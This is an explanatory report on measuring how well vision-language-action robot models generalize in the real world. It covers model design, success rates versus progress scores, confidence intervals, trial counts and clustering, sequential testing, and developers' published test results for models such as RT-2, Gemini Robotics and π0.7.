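# Measuring generalization of vision-language-action models in the real world

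## What these models do and what a claim of generalization says

A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a neural network that takes camera images and a plain-language instruction and outputs movements for a robot. Engineers use VLA models mostly for manipulation, which includes grasping, carrying, opening, folding and wiping. Earlier learning methods produced a separate controller for each robot, task and room. A VLA model starts from a network already trained on images and text from the web. Engineers hope that what the network has learned, such as what mugs look like and where sinks tend to be, will carry over to kitchens where nobody has collected robot data. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey of 89 works, traces the term to RT-2, a 2023 model that represented robot actions as text tokens.

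Most commercial robots work in factories and warehouses, where the operator fixes the objects and their positions in advance. In homes, both vary, so developers care about generalization, which is performance under conditions that differ from the training data in a specified way. Several developers now report that their models handle objects, instructions and entire homes that were not in the training data. How much a reader can learn from these reports depends on how the model works, what data it was trained on, and what the testers counted as a success.

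### From picture to movement

A two-armed robot on wheels stands in a kitchen and receives the instruction "put the mug in the sink". Its trained controller, called a policy, maps what the robot senses to what it does. At each decision, the policy receives an observation made up of the current camera images, the instruction, and the robot's own state, mainly its joint angles. The robots used for housework in *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) have a camera on each wrist and two between the arms, one facing forward and one backward.

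In the pretrained vision-language part of the model, an image encoder turns each picture into a series of vectors in the same format as those for the words of the instruction, and a large transformer network processes both together. Because the network has already learned from web data to link the word "mug" to the look of mugs, it can pick out the right object on the counter even if no robot has ever handled it.

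The policy then outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of future movements predicted together. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes a model whose chunks hold 50 actions, or one second of movement on a robot that takes 50 commands per second. Each action is a list of target values for the joints and grippers (on the π0.5 robots, 18 or 19 numbers that also cover the torso and the wheels). Some models generate these values one token at a time, as a chatbot generates text. π0 instead uses flow matching. It starts with a chunk of random numbers A and turns it into a usable movement in ten steps, each time replacing A with A + 0.1 × v(A, o), where o is the observation and v is a correction that the network has learned to compute. A simple controller then drives the motors toward the targets. The π0.5 system has no separate planner or collision check between the network and the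 motors.

The robot carries out part of the chunk, takes new pictures and predicts again. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) executes 15 or 25 of the 50 actions in a chunk before switching to the next one, so most of its robots get a new prediction every 0.3 or 0.5 seconds. The first few chunks bring the gripper to the mug, and later ones close the gripper, lift and carry the mug, and let it go.

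The policy outputs actions in chunks because the network is slow. One pass takes 50 to 300 milliseconds, according to *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026), while the joints need a new target at least every 20 milliseconds. The policy can't react to changes during the part of a chunk that the robot is executing, so if somebody nudges the mug then, the arm keeps moving toward the mug's old position.

Models divide the work differently. π0.5 first writes a subtask in text, such as "pick up the mug", and then predicts a chunk of actions to carry it out. Figure's *Helix*, a model for the company's humanoid robots, uses a large network to interpret the scene and the instruction seven to nine times a second and a small one to issue movements 200 times a second. With either design, the robot can fail to get the mug to the sink because the policy went for the wrong object, misjudged the distance or closed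 the gripper on a wet handle. A count of failures doesn't distinguish these causes.

### Training and fine-tuning

VLA models learn mainly by imitation. A person steers the robot through a task by remote control while the robot records its images, joint angles and movements. Training then makes the network more likely to produce the recorded movements when given the recorded images and the instruction. π0 learned from about 10,000 hours of such demonstrations on seven robot configurations, as well as a public collection of robot data. Demonstrations are expensive, so developers mix in other material. Only about 400 hours of π0.5's data showed mobile robots doing household tasks, in roughly 100 homes; 97.6% of the examples in its first training phase came from other sources, including stationary robots, laboratory recordings and captioned web images. Some developers add first-person video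 of people working with their hands. Kadam and Parsa cite 20,000 hours of it for one version of NVIDIA's GR00T model. π0.7's training data also includes failed attempts, each labeled for speed, quality and mistakes, so that the operator can request good performance at test time.

Fine-tuning is further training of such a pretrained model on demonstrations of a particular task, robot or place. It can need little data: several of the works in Kadam and Parsa's survey adapt a model to a new task with about 50 demonstrations. The meaning of a test result depends on where those demonstrations were recorded. If the testers recorded them in the kitchen where they later ran the test, the score shows how well the model adapts to that kitchen and is not evidence about how it would perform in others. If they recorded them in a different kitchen, the score shows how well the model performs a task it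 was trained on in a kitchen that is new to it.

### Trials, success rates and progress scores

A trial, or rollout, is one attempt by a policy at one task, from a set starting state to success, failure or timeout. In *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) define a task as a distribution of starting states (where the mug may stand, what else is on the counter), an instruction, and a success function that maps everything that happened in the trial to 1 or 0. The testers set up one starting state, run the policy and apply the function. They also need a rule for when to stop. In one of their two case studies, Gao and colleagues ended a trial when the robot succeeded, reached a dangerous or irrecoverable state, or had run for 100 time steps. A longer time limit would let some slow policies pass.

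The success rate is the share of trials in which the robot completed the whole task under the stated criterion. A progress score gives credit for unfinished work: it is the average share of a task's steps that the robot completed. The two can diverge widely on the same trials. For a task called "Dishes in Sink", in which four dishes start near a sink, Black and colleagues award one point for each dish the robot picks up and one for each dish it places in the sink, eight in all. Suppose that a policy makes five attempts, with these invented results:

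| Trial | Dishes picked up | Dishes in the sink | Points out of 8 | Whole task done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 8 | yes |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 7 | no |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 | no |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 6 | no |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 6 | no |

The policy earned 34 of 40 points, a progress score of 85%. It finished the task in one of five trials, a success rate of 20%. If it had dropped one dish beside the sink in the first trial, the progress score would have been 82.5% and the success rate 0%.

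Both numbers are reasonable to report. When no policy completes a long task, every success rate is zero, and only a progress score can distinguish a policy that nearly finishes from one that never starts. But a progress score depends on the choices of whoever wrote the rubric. Under the rubric above, a robot that lifts every dish and drops it on the floor gets half the points. Black and colleagues' rubric for making a bed gives two of its five points for doing the job "very neatly", which a person has to judge. Completing 85% of the steps may also be of little use to someone who wants an empty counter or an unbroken mug.

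The labels are not reliable either. *π0.5* (2025), the web article in which the robotics company Physical Intelligence presents its model, uses "success rate" for an average over subtasks, such as the percentage of objects that ended up in their proper place, which this report calls a progress score. Ai and colleagues use "instruction following success rate" for the percentage of individual instructions the robot followed, in scenarios of three to six instructions each. Both usages are explained where they appear, but readers who see only a quoted percentage miss the explanation.

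### The ways a test can differ from training

Gao and colleagues call the evaluation of generalization "the Wild West of modern robotics", since each group of researchers picks its own changes and tests those. Their remedy is to start from a base task and classify every change to it by what it does to the policy's inputs and outputs. A change is visual if the robot's first images look different, semantic if the instruction is different, and behavioral if a perfect policy would have to move differently. One change can be several of these at once, which yields seven possible combinations, and within the combinations the taxonomy lists 22 finer axes. Most of the dimensions that developers' claims mention fit into this scheme:

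| Dimension | Example with the mug | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| Object appearance | a red mug where training had white ones | visual |
| Object shape | a tall mug with a thin handle | visual and behavioral |
| Object position | the mug lies on its side at the back of the counter | visual and behavioral |
| Background and lighting | a patterned worktop, evening light | visual |
| Camera view | the front camera sits ten centimeters higher | visual |
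| Instruction wording | "place the mug in the sink" | semantic |
| Task | "rinse the mug", with the same mug and sink | semantic and behavioral |
| Embodiment | a longer arm with another type of gripper | visual and behavioral |
| Place | a kitchen in another home | usually many of the above together |

Visual and behavioral changes require different things of a policy. It can handle a red mug by ignoring the color and repeating a movement from its training data, but a mug on its side needs a different grasp. Some changes are not visible in the image. For example, a mug full of water looks much like an empty one from the side, but the robot has to carry it level. Gao and colleagues classify such cases under hidden properties, along with friction and fragility. A new kind of object, such as a ladle that the instruction names, changes the image, words and movement together.

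The taxonomy has no separate axis for place because Gao and colleagues concentrate on what they call atomic changes, made one at a time so that a drop in performance can be traced to a cause. Moving the robot to another family's kitchen changes the worktop, lighting, counter height, clutter and mug together. A trial there is closer to what a buyer would experience, but a failure is hard to explain. Good results on each change alone don't guarantee a good result on all of them combined, since a policy may cope with dim light or an unfamiliar mug but not with both at once.

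Each of these differences also needs a baseline. Gao and colleagues set theirs by collecting demonstrations of the base task in the same scene where they run the test, then changing one thing. They contrast this with a test that defined its changes relative to a scene in someone else's dataset. The testers had to rebuild that scene, and any flaw in the copy would be an unplanned change. With the largest models, the baseline is unclear for another reason. Ai and colleagues concede that their dataset holds so many scenes and behaviors that they cannot say for certain which tasks are "seen" and which "unseen". Even if nobody deliberately collected data for a skill, the dataset may contain it under another label or as a by-product of another task.

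### What "zero-shot" leaves open

Developers call a test zero-shot when the policy gets no further training on data from the test setting. The term does not specify what that setting is, and authors define it in different ways.

The π0.5 experiments took place in new homes, but the four household tasks scored were all in the training data. *Helix* uses "zero-shot" for new objects, and Figure excluded from the tests every item that its robots had handled in training. *Large Video Planner Enables Generalizable Robot Control* (2025) reserves the term for tasks unlike any in training, which it regards as harder. It points out that most tests of robot models vary the objects and their positions but use only a small set of verbs, such as "pick" and "fold". A robot that puts mugs in sinks in a stranger's house and a robot that rinses a mug for the first time in a familiar laboratory kitchen may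 therefore both be called zero-shot, although success at one task is little evidence of success at the other.

Some tests change several things at once. *RDT2* (2026) reports tests in which the robot, scenes, objects and instructions were all absent from training, and the model was not fine-tuned. According to the paper, the developers used three scenes that are not in the training set, bought new objects, and compared the test instructions with the training instructions to remove duplicates. The tasks were simple (pick up, place, wipe, press, shake). Ai and colleagues use the term for a robot that folds a shirt when all the folding data came from other robots. In some of their longer tasks, a person also talks the robot through the steps with instructions such as "open the air fryer". The robot gets no additional training before these coached attempts, but the person supplies the plan.

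### The form of a complete claim

"The model generalizes to new homes" is therefore an incomplete claim. A complete claim includes the policy, the change from training, the population of conditions, the success criterion and the number of trials. Here is an example with invented numbers: "We tested version 3 of the policy, which was trained on demonstrations of this task but on no data from the test homes. It moved one mug from the counter to the sink in 33 of 60 trials, with five trials in each of twelve homes whose owners had answered an advertisement. A trial succeeded if the mug was in the sink, unbroken, within two minutes and nobody had helped the robot."

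Each part of the claim prevents a misreading. Companies often replace their models and fine-tune them for particular tests, so a product line's name does not identify a policy. The description of the change from training has to include what stayed the same, which here is the task. The population of conditions covers the range of homes, mugs and starting positions that the trials are meant to represent, and how the testers chose among them. Three kitchens that the developer picked because the robot fits through the door represent a narrower range than twelve volunteers' homes, which can represent homes of that sort. The criterion needs a time limit and a rule about help. It also needs a rule about which attempts count, because some trials are cut short. Black and colleagues, for instance, removed episodes that they had cancelled because of robot failures, time limitations or other causes.

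The number of trials determines how far chance alone could have moved the result, which statisticians express with a confidence interval. How the trials are spread across homes also matters. Five trials in each of twelve homes provide less information about homes in general than one trial in each of sixty, because trials in the same kitchen share its light, counter and sink.

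## What a small number of trials can show

A policy that puts the mug in the sink in nine of ten trials may have a true success rate above or below 90%. Statisticians treat each trial as a coin flip that comes up "success" with an unknown probability p, the policy's true success rate. Testers see only the number of successes s in n trials, which varies by chance from one test to the next. A policy with a true rate of 70% will score nine or ten out of ten in about 15% of ten-trial tests.

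The coin model assumes that all trials come from the same distribution of starting states, and that the outcome of one trial carries no information about the outcome of another. Robot tests often violate the second assumption, but the consequences are easier to understand after working through the simple case.

### From a count to an interval

A 95% confidence interval is a range for p computed from the count. If testers repeated the whole experiment many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The textbook formula for the interval is p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ = s/n is the observed rate. This formula fails when a policy succeeds every time. After 10 successes in 10 trials, the term under the root is zero and the interval shrinks to exactly 100%, even though a policy with a lower true rate could also succeed 10 times in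 a row.

The Wilson interval avoids this. It contains every value of p for which the observed rate would lie within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error computed from p itself instead of from p̂. Solving for the two ends gives

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For a perfect score, the upper end is 100% and the lower end simplifies to n/(n + z²). Ten successes in ten trials therefore give a lower end of 10/13.84, or 72%. One failure in ten lowers the range to 60–98%.

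The Clopper-Pearson interval, also called the exact interval, is calculated directly from the probabilities of the coin flips. Its lower end is the value of p at which a result at least as good as the observed one would occur only 2.5% of the time. For 20 successes in 20 trials, p²⁰ = 0.025, which gives the 83.2% that Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) report in *Physical AI*, a survey of learning-based robotics.

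If the coin model holds, the exact interval covers the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is. The Wilson interval's coverage is close to 95% on average but can fall below it for particular rates. The exact interval is usually wider, but it is the better choice when somebody will rely on the bound as a guarantee, which is why *CORE-RL* (2026) uses it to certify a controller's failure probability. The same calculation can bound the rate of a failure that has never occurred. The Wilson interval is adequate for describing an ordinary test result.

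| Result | Observed rate | Wilson interval | Exact interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 90% | 60–98% | 55–100% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 72–100% | 69–100% |
| 10 of 20 | 50% | 30–70% | 27–73% |
| 14 of 20 | 70% | 48–85% | 46–88% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% | 84–100% | 83–100% |
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 83–94% | 82–95% |

Both methods leave a wide range after ten or twenty trials, so the choice between them matters much less than the number of trials. For observed rates between 25% and 75% and at least 36 trials, the margin is about 1/√n on either side, according to Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* Halving the margin therefore takes about four times as many trials. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) calculates that a policy with a success rate near 50% needs 21 trials for a margin of 20 points, 93 for a margin of 10 and 381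 for a margin of 5.

An average over many tasks can hide how uncertain the result for each task is. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark with ten trials per task, gives a margin of error of about 30 percentage points for a single task with a success rate near 50%. It therefore reports only results across all tasks, and it recommends at least 100 trials per task for claims about individual tasks. If a chart compares success rates on twelve household chores with ten trials each, the differences between chores mostly reflect chance.

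### Comparing two policies

Suppose that policy A succeeds in 14 of 20 trials and policy B in 10 of 20, a gap of 20 percentage points. Their intervals in the table overlap from 48% to 70%, but a direct test can detect a difference even when two intervals overlap slightly. If both policies had a true success rate of 60%, their scores would still differ by four or more successes in about a quarter of such comparisons, so this result doesn't show that A is better than B.

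The significance level of a statistical test is the highest false-alarm rate the tester accepts. At a 5% level, the test will declare a difference between two equally good policies at most one time in twenty. Power is the probability that the test detects a real difference of a given size, so a test with 80% power misses such a difference one time in five. Lowering the significance level without adding trials also lowers the power.

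For two policies with true rates p₁ and p₂, whose average is p̄, the number of trials each policy needs at 5% significance and 80% power is approximately

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)².

Distinguishing a 50% success rate from a 70% one takes 93 trials per policy. Distinguishing 60% from 70% takes 356, the figure Gao, Gautam and colleagues give, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of trials needed. With only 20 trials per policy, an experiment has about a 25% chance of detecting a true difference between 50% and 70%.

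A non-significant result is therefore weak evidence that two policies are equal. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues tested two open-source VLA models on a robot, giving each 100 attempts to put a carrot on a plate. OpenVLA succeeded in 76% of trials and Octo in 68%, and none of the statistical tests they applied found a significant difference. They estimate that if these were the true rates, an evaluator would have to plan for up to 500 trials per policy. OpenVLA may well be the better model at this task, but 100 trials each were too few to show it. *VoLo* (2026) tests several versions of a system for long manipulation tasks on a real robot and, because the intervals overlapped heavily, does not claim that any version is better than another.

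Testers can run fewer trials by matching them. They put the mug in the same spot for both policies, run one policy after the other, and count only the starting states where one succeeded and the other failed, since the rest don't show which policy is better. In Abuelsamen's calculation, telling a 50% success rate from a 70% one takes 57 matched pairs if the policies' outcomes differ on 30% of starting states. That makes 114 trials, compared with 186 without matching. If the outcomes differ on half of the starting states, matching doesn't reduce the number of trials. Testers have to guess in advance how often the outcomes will differ, and Abuelsamen notes that published work does not report this rate.

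More comparisons also mean more chances for error. Twelve methods and seven types of test give 84 intervals, and if these are 95% intervals, about four will miss the true rate even if everything is done right. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the accepted chance of a false alarm among the comparisons. A tester who makes three comparisons and accepts a 3% chance of any false alarm runs each comparison at 1%.

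### Trials that share a home or an object

If a policy cannot detect the edge of a dark steel sink, it will fail all five trials in that kitchen, and the fifth failure adds little information beyond the first. Trials grouped by home, object or session are called clustered trials.

The usual correction is to divide the number of trials by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials per cluster and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two trials in the same cluster. The result is the effective number of trials, which is how many independent trials would carry the same information. If the clusters are kitchens, ρ is 0 when trials in the same kitchen are no more alike than trials in different kitchens, and 1 when all the trials in a kitchen end the same way.

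The invented result from the previous section was 33 successes in 60 trials, with five trials in each of twelve homes. If the trials were independent, the Wilson interval would be 42% to 67%. If ρ, the correlation between trials in the same home, is 0.4, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.4 = 2.6. The 60 trials then give about as much information as 23 independent trials, and the interval widens to 35% to 73%.

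Running more trials in the same homes would barely improve the precision of a claim about homes in general. With 100 trials in each of the twelve homes, 1,200 altogether, the effective number would rise only to about 30. More trials in those homes could not raise it further, because its limit is the number of homes divided by ρ. One trial in each of sixty homes would give an effective number of 60. It is also hard to estimate ρ from a dozen homes, so a tester can show the interval for several plausible values, or compute one success rate per home and treat the home as the unit of analysis.

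The same reasoning applies to unseen objects. Abuelsamen recommends 20 objects with five trials each for a first look, which gives a margin of about 20 points, and 93 objects for a margin of 10. These figures are cautious because they treat each object as a single yes-or-no result, as if ρ were 1. If ρ were 0.4, the 100 trials on 20 objects would be equivalent to 38 independent trials, for a margin of about 15 points. Under either assumption, 95 successes in 100 trials with only four new mugs are weak evidence of how a policy would handle other new mugs.

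Published intervals often ignore clustering. The real-robot test of *VoLo* had three trials on each of 14 tasks, and the interval treats all 42 trials as independent. If repeated attempts at the same task had a correlation of 0.5, the 42 trials would give only as much information as 21 independent ones. In one test, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues had a robot fold a towel from five chosen starting states, ten times each. Those 50 trials can give a good estimate of the success rate from those five states, but much less information about the other ways a towel can lie on a table.

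Trials run close together in time can also form clusters. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a test that runs through sunset, so the lighting changes between trials. If the testers run all of policy A's trials in the afternoon and all of policy B's in the evening, they cannot tell whether a difference in results comes from the policies or the light. Interleaving the two policies' trials in random order prevents this.

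### Getting more from each trial

A tester who plans a fixed number of trials may waste most of them when one policy is clearly better. But checking the result every few trials and stopping as soon as it is significant invalidates the test, because each check is another chance for a false positive. Adding trials to a result that just missed significance causes the same problem. Statisticians call both practices p-hacking.

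Sequential tests let an evaluator check the results repeatedly during an experiment. In STEP, a sequential test by Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, the evaluator first sets the significance level and the largest number of trials the budget allows. A computer then calculates which combinations of successes are lopsided enough to justify stopping at each stage. If the significance level is 5%, it spreads that risk of a false alarm evenly over the planned trials, so the total risk never exceeds 5% however often the evaluator checks.

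The towel test compared two checkpoints, which are saved versions of the same policy from different points in its training. The earlier checkpoint succeeded in 56% of 50 trials and the later one in 92%. STEP needed 19 to 23 trials per checkpoint to reach a decision, depending on the maximum number of trials set beforehand. In another test, one policy's success rate at cleaning up a spill fell from 80% to 28% when the testers switched to a checkered towel and a taller mug. STEP detected the drop within 8 to 13 trials per condition.

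The reduction in trials of up to 32% is relative to earlier sequential tests and comes from hard comparisons. STEP works only with success-or-failure outcomes and assumes independent trials from an unchanging distribution. It can also end without a decision when the evidence is too weak, as in the carrot test. A tester who stops early should not report an ordinary Wilson interval, because its coverage assumes the number of trials was fixed in advance. Abuelsamen instead recommends a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that stays valid whenever the tester stops.

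Another way to save trials is to compare progress scores, which can separate two policies even when neither finishes the task. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) introduces a sequential test for such scores. The test works like a running bet that the new policy is better. The evaluator starts with one unit of evidence and, after each pair of trials, multiplies the total by 1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀), where r₁ and r₀ are the scores of the new and the old policy on a scale from 0 to 1. The stake, ξ, is a number between 0 and 1 that the evaluator sets using only earlier trials.

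If the new policy is no better, the evidence does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The evaluator can therefore stop once the evidence reaches 20 and declare the new policy better. With a stake of 0.5, if the new policy leads by half the scale in every pair, the evidence grows by 25% with each pair and passes 20 after 14 pairs.

To measure the savings, the researchers reanalyzed an earlier study that compared a pretrained policy with single-task policies trained from scratch. For each task, the study used 200 simulated or 50 real trials per policy. Sequential testing with progress scores would have reduced the planned number of trials by about 70% in simulation and about 45% on real robots. On real robots, it needed 24% to 30% fewer trials than STEP did with success-or-failure results. For cutting an apple, the test with progress scores reached a decision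 after 29 trials per policy, while none of the success-or-failure tests had reached one after 50. For installing a bicycle brake rotor, no method reached a decision.

The test assumes independent trials and scores with a fixed minimum and maximum. A more important limitation is that it compares average progress, so it may show that one policy gets further through a task without showing that it finishes more often. This is often good enough for developers choosing between two training methods, but a buyer who needs the job finished still has to look at the success rate.

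When the question is whether a single policy is good enough, only a lower bound on its success rate matters. Vincent and colleagues put the whole 5% error on that side, which gives a higher bound than the lower end of a two-sided interval. For 20 successes in 20 trials, the ordinary one-sided exact bound is already 86.1%, compared with 83.2% for the two-sided interval. They then tighten the bound further by adding a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes. This smooths out the jumps between whole numbers that make the exact bound lower than necessary, and it gives the tightest possible bound with the same guarantee.

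They applied the bound to a policy trained to pour ice from a red cup into a sink. With unfamiliar objects of other colors on the table, the robot succeeded in 38 of 50 trials, which puts the lower bound on its success rate at 64.1%. With another red object in view, it succeeded in 4 of 50, and the lower bound was 3.5%. A user who requires a success rate of at least 60% could accept the policy in the first setting but not in the second.

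Using a random number raises the lower bound only modestly here. The ordinary one-sided exact bound is about 64.0% for 38 successes and 2.8% for 4. The difference is larger with fewer trials. Because of the random number, two testers with identical results can report slightly different bounds, which some readers will find odd. The method also assumes a plan fixed in advance, so a tester who keeps going until enough successes have come in violates its assumptions.

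Simulation is another source of cheap trials. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines a few real trials with many simulated ones and corrects the simulator's error using matched pairs of real and simulated trials. According to Abuelsamen, this reduces the number of real trials needed by up to a quarter when simulated and real outcomes agree closely, but does not reduce it when they are unrelated.

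### Errors that more trials do not remove

An interval accounts for chance in the trials that the testers ran, but not for conditions they never sampled. The bound of 64.1% for pouring ice would have been just as valid if nobody had tested with a second red object, and the drop to 8% would have gone unnoticed. People are also bad at guessing which changes matter. In simulated tests, Vincent and colleagues recolored the objects in several familiar tasks. A policy for lifting cubes performed about as well with a blue cube, but a policy for fitting a square part onto a peg did much worse when the part was tan. A thousand more trials with the original colors would have narrowed the interval without revealing either result.

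Choosing a checkpoint creates a different error. Developers save many versions of a policy during training and often test several of them on the robot. Suppose that five checkpoints all have a true success rate of 60% and each gets 20 trials. The best of the five will score 72.5% on average, by luck, and an interval computed from its 20 trials will be centered too high. Developers can avoid this by picking the checkpoint with one set of trials and measuring it with a fresh set. Even then, the result applies only to that checkpoint. Training the same model again from a different random start may produce a better or worse policy, and repeated trials of one trained policy cannot show how much training results vary.

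Evaluators can also bias the result. An evaluator who knows which policy is the new one may place the mug more conveniently for it, count a doubtful placement as a success, or cancel an attempt that is going badly. If a policy succeeds in 15 of 20 trials and the evaluator discards three failures as "technical problems", its success rate rises from 75% to 88%. Gao, Gautam and colleagues recommend matched starting states, a random or alternating order, and evaluators who don't know which policy is running. Rules for what counts as success and when to discard a trial also help, provided that the evaluators write them before the first trial.

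Automatic scoring replaces the evaluator's bias with the errors of a classifier. If a classifier accepts 10% of failures and rejects 5% of successes, a policy with a true success rate of 20% would score 27% on average. After 1,000 trials the interval would be narrow, from about 24% to 30%, but would not contain the true rate. Detecting this error requires comparing the classifier's labels with careful human labels on the kinds of failure that this policy produces.

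## Developers' laboratory tests with unseen objects, instructions and tasks

Much of the evidence for generalization comes from the developers' own laboratories, where the people who trained a policy also choose the test objects, run the robot and score the trials. They have an interest in the result, but they can also test an old and a new model on the same setup and check what data each was trained on, which outsiders usually can't do.

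In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind tested RT-2 in about 6,000 trials, some with familiar tasks and others with unseen objects, backgrounds or environments. RT-2 succeeded in 62% of the unseen cases, compared with 32% for RT-1, a predecessor that did not start from a vision-language model. The improvement was mainly in recognition. RT-2 could pick out objects that appeared only in its web training images, but its developers acknowledged that it had learned no movements beyond those in the robot data.

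OpenVLA (2024) tested new object positions, sizes and shapes separately from new backgrounds and instructions, with ten trials on each of 17 tasks for one robot and five on each of 12 tasks for another. The model's average success rate was 16.5 percentage points above that of a much larger version of RT-2. Later developers also tested entirely new tasks, as well as skills demonstrated only on a different robot.

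### The Gemini Robotics benchmark

*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) describes a benchmark of 230 tasks for three robots: the two-armed ALOHA and Bi-arm Franka, and the humanoid Apollo. The testers interleave the models' trials on the same robot workstation and sort the differences from training into four categories. The team compared Gemini Robotics 1.5 with two older models on ALOHA, and the scores below come from Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemini Robotics 1.5*.

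| Category | What differs from training | Progress score |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar conditions | nothing deliberate | 0.83 |
| Visual | background, lighting, textures, distracting objects | 0.81 |
| Instruction | paraphrases, typos, other languages, more or less detail | 0.76 |
| Task | a new task in a new scene, such as stamping a sheet of paper | 0.70 |
| Action | starting positions, object shapes, new combinations of learned movements | 0.54 |

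Gemini Robotics 1.5 scored higher than both older models in every category. The categories contain different tasks, so the two-point drop for new lighting and the 29-point drop for new movements do not measure the effects of those changes alone. On ALOHA, the familiar condition consists of 20 dexterous tasks, and the visual tests use other tasks. The team calls task generalization the most comprehensive category because it requires new movements as well as new words and scenes, yet its score is higher than the action score. Some of the gaps between categories probably reflect differences in task difficulty and scoring. The low action score fits the experience with RT-2, because web pages contain pictures and words but hardly any robot movements.

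The rubrics give substantial partial credit. A robot that moves the stamp over the paper without stamping it gets 0.75, and the humanoid gets 0.5 for putting the wrong object in the bag. Across ten of the new tasks, the highest score a robot can get without succeeding averages 0.65. A progress score of 0.70 could therefore in principle correspond to a success rate anywhere from under 10% to 70%. The team charts success rates in an appendix, where the new model also leads.

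The team also tested each robot on tasks that had been demonstrated only on another robot. ALOHA's own data mostly shows tabletop work, while the Franka data includes taking tools off a vertical panel, so ALOHA got ten tasks that involved hanging, unhanging and unplugging things. The Franka arms got 11 tasks and the humanoid seven, including opening a wardrobe, a movement missing from its own data. Models trained on a single robot's data did poorly. Adding data from the other robots helped the humanoid most, and a training method called Motion Transfer brought further gains, mainly for the other two robots. Because the tasks stayed the same and only the training differed, the experiment provides some evidence of what caused the improvement.

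Figures for the newer models are less informative about generalization. Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemini Robotics 2*, claims that the model can complete tasks it has not been trained on but gives no supporting numbers. Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2* lists the company's success rates by task, which range from 32% to 92%. The humanoid succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb and 36% of attempts to screw one in. The article does not say whether the robot had practiced with the same objects. Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (2026) states that a new robot body still requires fine-tuning, typically with fewer than 200 examples.

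Gemini Robotics 2.5 followed in November 2026. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) reports laboratory tests on more than 200 tasks, with success rates 30% to 100% higher than those of earlier versions. If these are relative gains, a robot that used to succeed in 36% of attempts would now succeed in 47% to 72%. The gains are not by themselves evidence of generalization, because they could come from better performance on familiar tasks.

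### Testing π0.7 with new instructions

Physical Intelligence compared π0.7, its April 2026 model, with the earlier π0.5 and π0.6. Ai and colleagues first gave the robot 14 sequences of instructions in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were absent from the training data. The robot had to tidy objects, open and close furniture and wipe up spills, and it followed far more of the instructions with π0.7 than with either earlier model. One pass through the sequences contains between 42 and 84 instructions, but they were all given in only six rooms.

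An instruction that looks new may still resemble one in such a large dataset, so the researchers wrote some deliberately odd ones. All three models could pick up a spoon from a cluttered desk when told to, but π0.7 did much better than the others when told to pick up "the object I would use to eat soup". It improved further with subgoal images, which are pictures of what the robot's cameras should show once the current step is done. A separate model, built on an image generation and editing network, produces these images, and the policy uses them as targets.

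In the training data, robots clear tables by putting dishes in a dish bin and garbage in the trash. In another test, the robot had to do the reverse, throwing away seven dishes and utensils and putting five pieces of garbage in the dish bin. A policy that ignored the instruction and sorted as usual would score close to zero. π0.7 did much better than its predecessors. When the researchers reversed a different routine by asking the robot to move food from the microwave to the fridge, it needed the subgoal images to succeed. Both tests are good evidence that the words influence what the robot does. They are weaker evidence that it can make new movements, because picking up a cup and dropping it into a bin is the same movement whichever bin it is.

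### Folding shirts with an unfamiliar robot

Most of the laundry demonstrations came from a pair of light arms fixed to a table. Ai and colleagues tested shirt folding on a pair of UR5e industrial arms, which are longer and heavier. The training data included other tasks on the UR5e arms but no folding. The shirt started flat, and the robot had to make three folds. A trial counted as a success only if the robot earned all six points, three of them for the quality of the finished fold.

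For comparison, ten of the company's most experienced remote operators tried the same task. They averaged 375 hours of practice across all robots but had never folded a shirt with the UR5e arms, and they got no warm-up.

| | Progress score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| π0.7 with subgoal images | 85.6% | 80% |
| Human operators | 90.9% | 80.6% |

The operators made three attempts each, 30 in all. No whole number of successes in 30 trials gives 80.6% (24 would be 80.0% and 25 would be 83.3%), so the published rate must come from a different count or a form of averaging that the paper doesn't explain. The paper also omits the number of trials the robot made. If it was also 30, the results would be compatible with a true difference of about 20 points in either direction. The operators' trials are also clustered by person. The results are therefore "comparable" only in a loose sense. The operators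 were also making their first attempts on an awkward machine, and practiced operators might do better.

The result is still strong evidence of transfer between robots. People demonstrating folding on the light arms usually approached the cloth with a tilted gripper. On the UR5e arms, π0.7 used a vertical grasp, which suits those arms' position beside the table, so it cannot have simply replayed the demonstrations. It may have learned vertical grasps from other tasks in the UR5e data and combined them with folding learned from the light arms' data.

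### New tasks and the role of coaching

In some short new tasks, the robot pressed the plunger of a French press, scooped rice into a cooker, wiped headphones and spun a desk fan, although nobody had collected demonstrations for any of these. Longer tasks, which can take up to five minutes, were too complex for one instruction. With step-by-step coaching from a person, the robot loaded an air fryer, emptied one and toasted a bagel. π0.5 and π0.6 did very poorly because they could not follow the coaching.

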